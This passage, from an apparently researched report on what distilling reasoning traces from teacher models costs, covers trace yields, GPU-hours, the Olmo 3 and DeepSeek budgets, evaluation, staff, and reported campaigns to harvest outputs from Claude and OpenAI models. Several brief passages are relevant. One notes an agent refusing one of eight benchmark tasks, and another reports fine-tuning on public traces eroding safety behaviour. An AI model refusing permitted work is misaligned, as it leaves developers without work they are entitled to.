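|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems, Claude 3.7 | Automatic verification | 10,000 | 5,800 | 58% | 7.5 cents |
| Court opinions, DeepSeek-R1 | Agreement with an expert's label | 10,000 | 7,360 | 74% | 5.9 cents |
| Court opinions, DeepSeek-R1 | Agreement with the majority of five answers | 10,000 | 8,300 | 83% | 5.2 cents |

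These yields are far above s1's 1.7%. Checking for correctness raised the cost of each kept trace by 20% to 70%, while s1's selection raised it almost sixtyfold.

A text search can discard good traces. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a small training set for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Its developers tried giving the teacher hints and then searching its traces for mentions of the hints. The search also flagged 9% to 21% of correct traces written without hints, so the developers stopped giving hints. After a language model read 1,144 traces from the first two rounds, they removed only 16. The final set had 1,824 traces averaging about 20,000 tokens, which would cost 7.5 cents each, or $137 in total.

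### Stronger models can be worse teachers

Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B raised the student's average score by 1.9 points when training on coding questions and 2.6 points when training on mathematics questions. Claude 3.7 was a slightly worse teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for code and science.

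The same thing happened with AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared five teachers that do well on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the tasks but the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, which leaves a student less to imitate.

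The most expensive teacher may therefore not be worth its price for general reasoning. But all these teachers could do a good share of the tasks, so the experiments don't show what happens when only one closed model has the ability a developer wants.

### GPU-hours for sampling and for training

Trace and training costs are both proportional to the number of tokens, so their ratio is the same at every dataset size. On the assumptions above, traces cost about ten times as much as training for a 7-billion-parameter student, and a little over twice as much for a 32-billion-parameter student, which takes more computation to train on the same traces.

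A developer who hosts the teacher can compare GPU-hours directly. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, list the H100 time for each stage of a project with Qwen models, for one pass over the data:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling traces from the teacher | About 50 | $150 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of the student | 9.8 | $29 |
| On-policy training, with the teacher scoring the student's own outputs | 196.8 | $590 |

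Sampling took about five times as long as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for five passes over the same traces would take 49 GPU-hours, about as long as sampling. Part of the difference between projects therefore comes from the number of training passes.

On-policy training took more than three times as long as sampling and fine-tuning together, because the student has to write new attempts throughout. Thinking Machines found that on-policy training needed much less compute than fine-tuning to reach the same score. Zhan and colleagues instead list the hours for one pass, regardless of how much the student learned from it.

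### Traces from agents that use tools

An agent's trace records the model's reasoning, the commands it gave and the computer's replies over a whole session. Two sets of these traces built by Raoof and colleagues averaged about 10,000 and 14,700 tokens per trace, close to the 11,600 in OpenThoughts. An agent's trace can still cost much more, because an API normally charges for rereading the whole conversation at every turn.

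For example, one of their 8-billion-parameter agents averaged 20 messages and 18,400 tokens per session on software repair tasks. If the conversation grows steadily, the agent reads an average of about 9,200 tokens before each message, or 184,000 in total. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, reading costs 55 cents and writing the agent's 4,300 tokens costs 6 cents. An ordinary 11,600-token reasoning trace would cost 17 cents at the same prices. Discounts for rereading stored text could lower the cost of the agent's trace to about 20 cents, so how much more it costs than an ordinary trace depends heavily on how the provider bills.

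Agents also need machines to work on. In their reinforcement-learning runs, Raoof and colleagues gave each attempt its own small virtual machine for up to 30 minutes. At that limit, 10,000 traces could take up to 5,000 machine-hours.

The developer may not need the expensive teacher model for the whole session. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a way to collect data in which the teacher takes only some of the steps, and it counts only the cost of those steps. It also shows that if developers keep only successful sessions, situations that the teacher rarely gets through become rare in the training set. These situations are also the most expensive to collect, because so few of the sessions can be kept.

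Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments with 10,000 traces each before building a set of 100,000. Training on that set raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. A student trained on 264,000 traces from another project scored 40.9%. One useful filter dropped sessions of fewer than five turns. With the total number of tokens held equal, a student trained on 9,859 longer sessions scored 3.5 points higher on average than one trained on 14,470 random sessions.

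More sessions on the same tasks stopped helping beyond about 31,600 traces. The team then had a language model rewrite 997 of the tasks into more than 21,000 versions, without adding new underlying problems. Scores rose again between 31,600 and 100,000 traces, by 7.7 points on software repair and 5.0 on command-line work. This fits the idea that larger sets give a student more varied practice with skills it has partly learned. The scores could also have risen because rewriting made some tasks easier to learn from.

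Training in these experiments took far more GPU-hours than the standard formula predicts. *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports 160 GPU-hours for each 10,000-trace run in its main text, while the running times in an appendix imply about 384. The formula gives between 19 and 28 at 50% utilisation. Long sessions are hard to train on efficiently, and the OpenThoughts training estimates above could be too low for the same reason. Traces would still be the larger expense if those estimates were scaled up by the factor that 160 hours implies, but training would be the larger expense at the factor that 384 hours implies.

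### Free traces and what they leave out

All these teams published their data or said they would, and so did others. A developer can download the 1.2 million traces in the latest OpenThoughts set, the 894,000 examples in SYNTHETIC-1, or the 100,000 agent sessions. Replacing the OpenThoughts set at 4.4 cents a trace would cost about $52,000.

That leaves only traces in subjects that the public sets don't cover, and general data may help there too. Guha and colleagues found that adding 31,000 coding traces to 31,000 science traces raised GPQA Diamond from 48.8% to 52.7%. It made no difference whether the coding traces alone had been good or bad for science. So adding free data to a specialist set can help a little, but most of the improvement comes from the specialist traces.

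Training on public data can also weaken a student's safety training, at no extra cost and without the developer intending it. On HarmBench, a test with 400 harmful requests, 14.5% of the original Qwen model's answers received the worst rating. After the model was trained on 1.2 million traces in mathematics, code and science, 55.5% did. Guha and colleagues think the lack of safety examples in their training data probably contributed.

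The number of traces a new subject would need is harder to estimate. Most of these experiments measure success with questions that have one checkable answer, and a high score may not carry over to slightly different problems. Guha and colleagues gave reasoning models several versions of a simple word problem that differed only in details such as the numbers. One 32-billion-parameter student was nearly always right on some versions and nearly always wrong on another. The dollars per point in the AIME24 table therefore don't measure the cost of dependable skill.

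The court-opinion task is the main exception to the focus on mathematics, code and science, and it was cheap. The 7-billion-parameter student labelled 27% of opinions correctly before training and 82% after training on 4,020 traces, compared with 74% for its teacher. Those traces were kept from about 5,440, which would have cost about $260 in total at 4.7 cents each. Majority voting worked almost as well as the experts' labels and would avoid paying the experts. But it requires answers that a program can compare, which was possible here because there were only three to choose from. Five long pieces of practical advice would rarely match closely enough for a program to tally them, so someone would have to read them.

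## Accounts of whole projects: failed runs, evaluation and staff

Few developers publish what they spent on runs that did not produce a final model. One of the fullest accounts is for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took for the 32-billion-parameter version. The team built it from scratch, so most of the cost was for work that a developer who downloads a free model can skip. But the paper also covers fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and describes the trial runs and testing for that stage as well as the run that worked.

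### The fine-tuning bill for Olmo 3

The whole job took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of general text, took 47 of those days. Post-training, which covers fine-tuning and everything after it, took the other nine, or 16% of the time. Its share of the processing may be smaller, because a reinforcement-learning run used only 224 GPUs. The $2.75 million figure assumes payment for all 1,024 GPUs throughout.

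The fine-tuning set had 2.25 million examples. Training made two passes over it and processed 45.2 billion tokens, so the set holds about 22.6 billion tokens, or 10,000 per example. At the Gemini 3.7 Flash price of $3.75 per million tokens, that much text would cost about $85,000. The Olmo team didn't have to buy it all, because about 940,000 of the examples came from OpenThoughts and the team reused the existing traces wherever they were complete. It generated many of the others with the open-weight QwQ-32B.

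The team fine-tuned the model four times, each with a different learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters). Each run occupied 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Evaluation, merging and checking then took about 12 more hours.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning run | 9,216 | $18,400 |
| All four runs | 36,864 | $73,700 |
| Evaluation, merging and checking, if they occupied the whole cluster | 12,288 | $24,600 |
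| Whole stage | 49,152 | $98,300 |

A cost figure covering only the final run, like those for s1 and Sky-T1, would have been $18,400, but the whole stage cost 5.3 times that. The comparison is slightly unfair because the finished model blends parameters from two of the four runs. If both count as final runs, the ratio falls to 2.7.

Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training is still weak, so they have to find the best settings for each base model by experiment. A developer who uses their recipe on a different base model may have to do the same.

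The $98,300 also leaves out the work of designing the recipe, which the team did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. For example, it trained eight trial models on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 examples each to decide what to put in the fine-tuning set. Together, eight such runs on a 7-billion-parameter model take less than a fifth of the computation of one full run at 32 billion, so this kind of experiment is fairly cheap. But the team also tested extensively, and its machines graded 17.2 million programs that its models wrote during development.

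A developer's skill also affects the cost. Fine-tuning ran eight times faster after the team switched training software. A less experienced developer could pay several times more than necessary for every run without realising it.

### DeepSeek's two published costs

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, has published two training costs that are easy to confuse. It put the cost of training V3, a general-purpose model, at $5.6 million, a figure US agencies have since criticised. The other figure, $294,000, covers only the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) both use a price of $2 per hour for the H800, a GPU related to the H100.

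| Model | Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 | Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 | Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | Training R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Both | All stages | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

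Scientific American makes the same distinction, so the $300,000 beneath its headline is the price of improving a model that DeepSeek already had.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the V3 figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also seems to exclude the cost of making the teacher, an R1-series model whose reasoning was distilled into V3 during post-training, because the cost table has no line for it.

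The R1 figure covers more of the project, since it includes R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. The published total is 3.6 times the cost of the run that produced R1 itself. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 GPUs, but gives no cost for those trials.

The data line is a rare record of what traces cost a developer that runs its own teacher. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, which it also used to fine-tune six smaller open-weight students. If the 5,000 hours produced all the examples, each cost 1.25 cents, about a quarter of what Bespoke Labs spent per R1 trace. Some examples were short pieces of writing, which would lower the average.

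The table does not list the cost of training the six students. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, two and a half passes over the data and 50% utilisation, training the 32-billion-parameter student would take about 1,100 GPU-hours and cost about $2,200, roughly a fifth of the cost of creating its data.

### How companies and small projects divide their compute

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went into released models. They converted the computation behind each company's released models into dollars and compared the result with its total spending on research computing. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch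 estimate.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Total for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The MiniMax share is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run spending went to one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind the video models.

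These totals include more than failed runs. Epoch AI separates OpenAI's final runs from "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for them, but research spending also pays for synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. The cost equation already has a separate term for traces, so a developer who applied OpenAI's ratio to training costs would count some data costs twice.

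Academic projects tend to report lower ratios, partly because they compare total compute with the compute for all the experiments in the paper, rather than for one run. *LinMix* (2026) presents a method for choosing the pretraining data mix. Its reported experiments, which included more than 7,000 small trial models, took about 34,000 GPU-hours. The paper estimates that the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, took 51,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5 times as many.

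*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates* (2026) compares ways of training models that reuse the same layers several times. The authors recorded 577 GPU-hours, of which new training took 278, or about half. Final evaluation took 78, and the rest included pilot runs and timing checks. The authors then did 36 more training runs to strengthen their results, which added 624 GPU-hours and more than doubled the total. They describe their accounting as incomplete.

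Two of the distillation projects described earlier allow a rougher calculation. If every run made the same number of passes over its data, the thousand or so OpenThoughts experiments together processed about 26 times as many traces as the final run. The agent experiments by Raoof and colleagues processed about 10 times as many as their final run.

### What someone copying a recipe still has to pay for

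A developer who copies a published recipe can skip much of this, including searches like the one behind OpenThoughts. If the base model and subject stay the same, one run may be enough.

Denain and Wu looked for this effect among companies, since a company behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

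Copying a published recipe is harder when the subject is new. The developer can't be sure that its data mix, number of passes or learning rate will still work, and a poor result doesn't show which of them is at fault. Bespoke Labs had NovaSky's complete recipe and still had to find out why the answer checker was rejecting good solutions.

Machine failures also cause delays. Ettinger and colleagues lost at least one of their five days of reinforcement learning to stability problems. A full set of trial runs for preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. A developer who rents machines by the hour also pays for them while they are idle, unless the provider gives refunds.

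I would therefore expect a copier's ratio to be well below OpenAI's in most cases.

The exception is a project with a very small final run, such as s1. Its other training runs took about 63 times as many GPU-hours as that run, mainly because one of them used all 59,000 traces.

### Why a 30-question test needs repeated runs

Some of the extra spending goes on finding out whether a run worked. If a student has a 50% chance of getting each of AIME24's 30 questions right, the standard error of its score is:

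√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points

About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this student could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%. The gap between two such students has a standard error of √2 × 9.1, or 12.9 points, so a gap of less than about 25 points could be chance.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the error. Ettinger and colleagues ask each AIME question 32 times. The table assumes 7,000 tokens per answer, about what s1 used.

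| Attempts per question | Standard error of one score | Gap needed between two students | Tokens per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 25 points | 0.2 million |
| 8 | 3.2 points | 9 points | 1.7 million |
| 32 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points | 6.7 million |
| 64 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 13.4 million |

At $3.75 per million tokens, 32 attempts per question cost $25, slightly more than the final training run for s1. Testing 1,000 trial students this way would cost $25,000. Answers can also be much longer. The Olmo team allows up to 32,768 tokens per answer and uses two years of the AIME, so testing one model could use 63 million tokens and cost $236 if every answer reached the limit.

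Repeating the test reduces the error from randomness in the student's answers, but not the error from the choice of its 30 questions. Suppose a student gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. In a single pass, randomness in its answers adds an error of 5.5 points, which 32 attempts reduce to 1 point. The choice of questions adds an error of 7.3 points, because another 30 might include more of the kind the student can solve.

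Repeated attempts are enough to show which of two students is better on a given test. Predicting how a student will do on new problems takes more questions, and in a subject with no public test someone has to write them, which can be slow. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a test of how well AI models plan research experiments, and estimates that its eight tasks took an average of 30 hours each to design and build. At an illustrative $100 an hour, building the test would cost $24,000.

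Testing agents also takes GPU time. TasteVal allows 40 H100-hours per attempt and gives each model six attempts at each of its eight tasks, so testing one model can take 1,920 GPU-hours. At $3 per hour, that is $5,760 before any charges for model use. Vals AI, which publishes model test results, lists costs of $113 to $455 per model for one task, in which an agent has 24 hours and one H100 to find a better way to compress a body of text.

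### Staff, and the AI agents that can replace some of them

GPU bills don't include wages. Olmo 3 has more than 60 authors. If each had spent only three months on it at $10,000 a month, their pay would have come to at least $1.8 million, about two-thirds of the $2.75 million for computing. The time and pay figures are only illustrative, but staff could easily be one of the two largest expenses in a project of this kind.

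Nathan Lambert, one of those authors, argues that most of the work comes after the first round of fine-tuning. In the essay *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert calls that round the start of a "long, strenuous process". To come close to the best open-weight models, a developer has to generate and filter more data, then do extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that finding the prompts is often the hardest part, especially when they need environments for later reinforcement learning. Lambert also says that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, and that it helps most when a model moves into a new subject.

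Olmo 3 gives some idea of how much the later stages add. The table shows scores for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| GPQA, science questions | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 77.9% | 88.2% |

The later stages clearly improved coding and instruction-following but barely changed the science score. They can also be expensive: after the first release, the Olmo team continued its best 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to $226,000, or 12 times the price of one fine-tuning run. Lambert's warning therefore applies mostly to developers who want a strong general model. Someone who wants one narrow ability might stop after fine-tuning, if it depends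 more on answering questions than on carrying out long tasks.

AI agents can now do part of the remaining work. In TasteVal, the model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's.

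The tasks included fine-tuning models and choosing training data, which are close to the work of training a student. Better choices of experiment would lower the number of runs in the cost equation, and cheaper labour would lower the staff term. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Choosing experiments is harder when an expert has to judge each result. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, so a developer can't assume that a commercial agent will do every task it is given.

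Agents have already done this work outside tests. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt.

Agents are weaker at inventing methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to improve a training recipe without internet access. The best results combined ingredients similar to ones already in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. AI as Normal Technology, a publication that has tested agents on open-ended research, lists a lack of creativity and judgment among their current limitations. These weaknesses do little to stop someone from copying a published recipe, which takes competent engineering more than new ideas. Poor judgment could still hurt the project if an agent wrongly decides that a student model is good enough.

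*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) itemises a bill of $7,703 for a month-long project that relied on agents. This included $4,040 for 2,020 GPU-hours and $3,339 for the use of two DeepSeek models. The agents processed 75 billion tokens through DeepSeek's API, 98% of which were stored text billed at a discount. At $100 an hour, the $3,339 would pay a human researcher for about 33 hours. The remaining $324 is too little to pay the people who steered the project, so their time would be an extra cost.

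### Low, middle and high multipliers

The evidence supports three rough multipliers for failed runs and evaluation. Multiplying the cost of the final run by one of them gives a figure that replaces the training and evaluation terms in the cost equation. Prompts, traces, curation and staff are extra.

| Case | Multiplier | Source | When it fits | A $450 final run becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | Preliminary work and failed jobs in *LinMix* | The developer copies a recipe with the same base model and a similar subject | $675 |
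| Middle | 5 | Four runs plus evaluation by Ettinger and colleagues | The developer has to find new settings for a different model or subject | $2,250 |
| High | 10 | OpenAI's spending, as estimated by Denain and Wu | The developer has to work out much of the recipe | $4,500 |

The low case is the least certain because the *LinMix* ratio starts from a full set of reported experiments, whereas a copier would start from a single run. The high case could be too low for a developer who repeats a search as wide as the one behind OpenThoughts. If the final run costs less than about $100, a flat allowance of around $1,000 is more realistic than any of the three cases, since the other training runs for s1 cost about $1,260 and a careful test can cost as much as the run itself.

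## Harvesting campaigns that AI companies have reported

Most of the costs cited so far come from developers who published what they did. The largest known harvests were secret, and the only public counts come from the companies that own the teacher models. These companies report the number of queries and accounts but not what the harvesters paid, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions about the length of each query and the rate charged for it.

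In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused a fourth, Alibaba, of running what it called the largest known campaign, from 22 April to 5 June, according to its letter to US lawmakers (cited in Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

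In September, OpenAI reported a campaign against its models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes low-level activity from 1 July that grew to 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

| Accuser | Accused company | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users | Average per account |
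|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | | |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | | |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | | |
| Anthropic, February | All three | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 690 |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 | 4 |

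Google reported a smaller campaign, with over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says Google pointed to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. At the 4.4 cents per trace used earlier, 100,000 requests would cost about $4,400.

Anthropic and OpenAI have named only companies in their accusations, and these companies have engineers to write prompts and clusters to train on the results. Their campaigns therefore show what an organisation can collect, but are little help in estimating what a lone attacker would spend. The reported campaigns are probably also larger than average, since providers are more likely to notice large ones.

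### From exchanges to tokens

Nathan Lambert estimated the size of the February campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million exchanges:

- **Low estimate:** 16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens
- **High estimate:** 16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

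Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so the two companies may have collected 8 to 20 times as much text.

Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, so its length is the least certain part of the estimate. Lambert's range fits a full reasoning trace or a whole agent session, since the public datasets described earlier average 10,000 to 14,700 tokens per trace. But if Anthropic counted every turn of a session as an exchange, 13 million exchanges could be as few as 650,000 sessions of 20 turns each.

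Some exchanges also produced no trace to train on. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic, and other harvesters had it write new tasks. The number of traces is therefore at most the number of exchanges, and probably well below it.

### The bill at list prices

The calculations below assume that Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written in February 2026. For the smaller Claude Sonnet, at an assumed $3 and $15, every figure would be 40% lower. The campaigns probably used a mixture of models.

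The cost also depends on how many of the tokens Claude wrote. Lambert refers to the length of each response, which suggests that Claude wrote all the tokens and that the prompts would cost extra. But Moonshot and MiniMax wanted examples of coding and tool use, where a model processes a long conversation again before writing a short reply. The table shows the cost of 150 to 400 billion tokens under three assumptions.

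| Tokens read and written | Average price per million | List price | At 70% off | At 90% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written | $25 | $3.8 million to $10 million | $1.1 million to $3 million | $380,000 to $1 million |
| Half read, half written | $15 | $2.3 million to $6 million | $680,000 to $1.8 million | $230,000 to $600,000 |
| 90% read, 10% written | $7 | $1.1 million to $2.8 million | $320,000 to $840,000 | $110,000 to $280,000 |

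The last two columns apply the discounts that Uren reports for resold access. The highest estimate is about 95 times the lowest. Lambert's range for length accounts for a factor of 2.7, the balance of reading and writing for 3.6, and the discount for 10.

The next table divides the cost among the companies, using the middle row's rate. It includes Alibaba on the same assumptions, although Alibaba's campaign came later and prices may have changed.

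| Company | Tokens | List price | With a 70% to 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $23,000 to $56,000 | $2,300 to $17,000 |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion | $510,000 to $1.3 million | $51,000 to $380,000 |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | $2 million to $4.9 million | $200,000 to $1.5 million |
| Alibaba | 288 to 720 billion | $4.3 million to $10.8 million | $430,000 to $3.2 million |

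MiniMax could easily have afforded its campaign, even at list prices. Denain and Wu found that the company spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025. At list prices, the campaign would have cost $2 million to $4.9 million, or 1.4% to 3.5% of that. A lone attacker couldn't pay that much, but might be able to pay for a harvest of DeepSeek's size.

The MiniMax figure could still be too high. The software-repair agent described earlier read about 9,200 tokens and wrote about 215 per turn. If a typical exchange was one such turn, it cost about 5 cents at the assumed Opus prices, and 13 million exchanges cost about $670,000.

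### Discounts on resold access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its February post says that the three companies bought access through resellers. Uren reports that the resellers' customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* puts the usual price at 10% of the original. Uren's account draws on ChinaTalk's, so the two estimates aren't independent. Neither comes from an invoice for one of the campaigns, and a company buying millions of exchanges may have paid a different rate from a student or programmer buying a few.

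Resellers can charge so little partly because they split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers and use free credits. Some also sell their customers' queries and responses as training data, which in effect funds part of the discount.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per usable trace. According to Uren, some resellers charge for a frontier model but send the request to a cheaper one. The real price is the discounted price divided by the share of responses that come from the right model:

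| Discount | Share from the right model | Price per genuine response, compared with list |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 25% | 120% |

These shares are illustrative, but they show that substitution can cancel a buyer's whole discount. The buyer would also have to pay for checks to find the substitutes, or risk training on the wrong model's output.

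Flat-rate subscriptions allow a rough check on the estimates. If each of the 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns had been a $20 subscription lasting one month, the total would have been $480,000, or about 3 cents per exchange. That is within the 1.5 to 11 cents that the middle assumptions imply with a discount, and close to the 4.7 cents that Bespoke Labs spent on each DeepSeek-R1 trace it kept. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts were paid subscriptions or how long they lasted.

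### The US advisory and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of harvesting from American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware. They also say the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

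The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek harvested. The general point is sound, although DeepSeek's report said the figure covers only the official training.

The added cost of harvested data is harder to estimate. At the middle rate of $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would cost at most $56,000, or 1% of $5.6 million. A harvest as large as MiniMax's would cost 35% to 87% of that amount. The agencies give the volume only as "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges" for all six companies. At the same rate, each billion tokens would cost $15,000, so tens of billions would add only a few hundred thousand dollars.

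The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek published the V3 cost in December 2024 and released R1 the next month. The original $5.6 million figure therefore can't have left out the cost of harvesting data from those eight. DeepSeek may have used that data for later versions of R1 and V3, which have separate costs. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have supplied data for the original V3.

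### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic said in February that it had "high confidence" in its attributions. It based them on technical records and, in some cases, on evidence from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and that the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans.

OpenAI has published less. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it described the July activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation" and blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of it. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 users may not belong to one harvest. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top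 Chinese lab of distilling models*, also presents the claim as OpenAI's allegation.

Both accusers sell models that compete with the ones they say benefited. Anthropic also supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and uses the campaigns to argue for them. It says much of the rapid progress of Chinese companies came from American models, so that progress doesn't prove the restrictions have failed. A provider's own logs are probably still the best record of how many queries it received. Its interests matter more when it interprets what the queries were for and how much they helped.

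### Did the harvested data make much difference?

The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. An article in Just Security, which covers law and national security, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". If the agencies and the article are right, the low prices of some Chinese models partly reflect training data that the developers got cheaply from other companies.

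Lambert doubts that the campaigns were crucial. In his February essay, he expected the DeepSeek harvest to have a negligible effect on the company's next model because 150,000 samples are barely enough for a serious experiment. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax harvests were large enough to improve those companies' models, but noted that outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse.

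Lambert also argues that Claude's responses can't replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, so a developer still has to pay for that computing. He has a professional interest in the question too, since he develops open models and relies on synthetic data, and he considers limits on distillation nearly impossible to enforce.

The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without the harvested data. Anthropic's February post doesn't include this comparison, and an outsider would need the companies' private data to make it.

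The two sides disagree less about narrow abilities. Lambert accepts that a developer with no training process for some ability can gain a great deal by quickly distilling data from the best model in that area. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. The effect on a company's whole model may therefore be a poor guide to the value of a harvest aimed at one subject.

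### How defences change the price of a trace

On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

OpenAI followed on 20 November with OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company had used automated attacks, which adapt to the defences, to test how often someone could extract a model's protected reasoning. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the average success rates:

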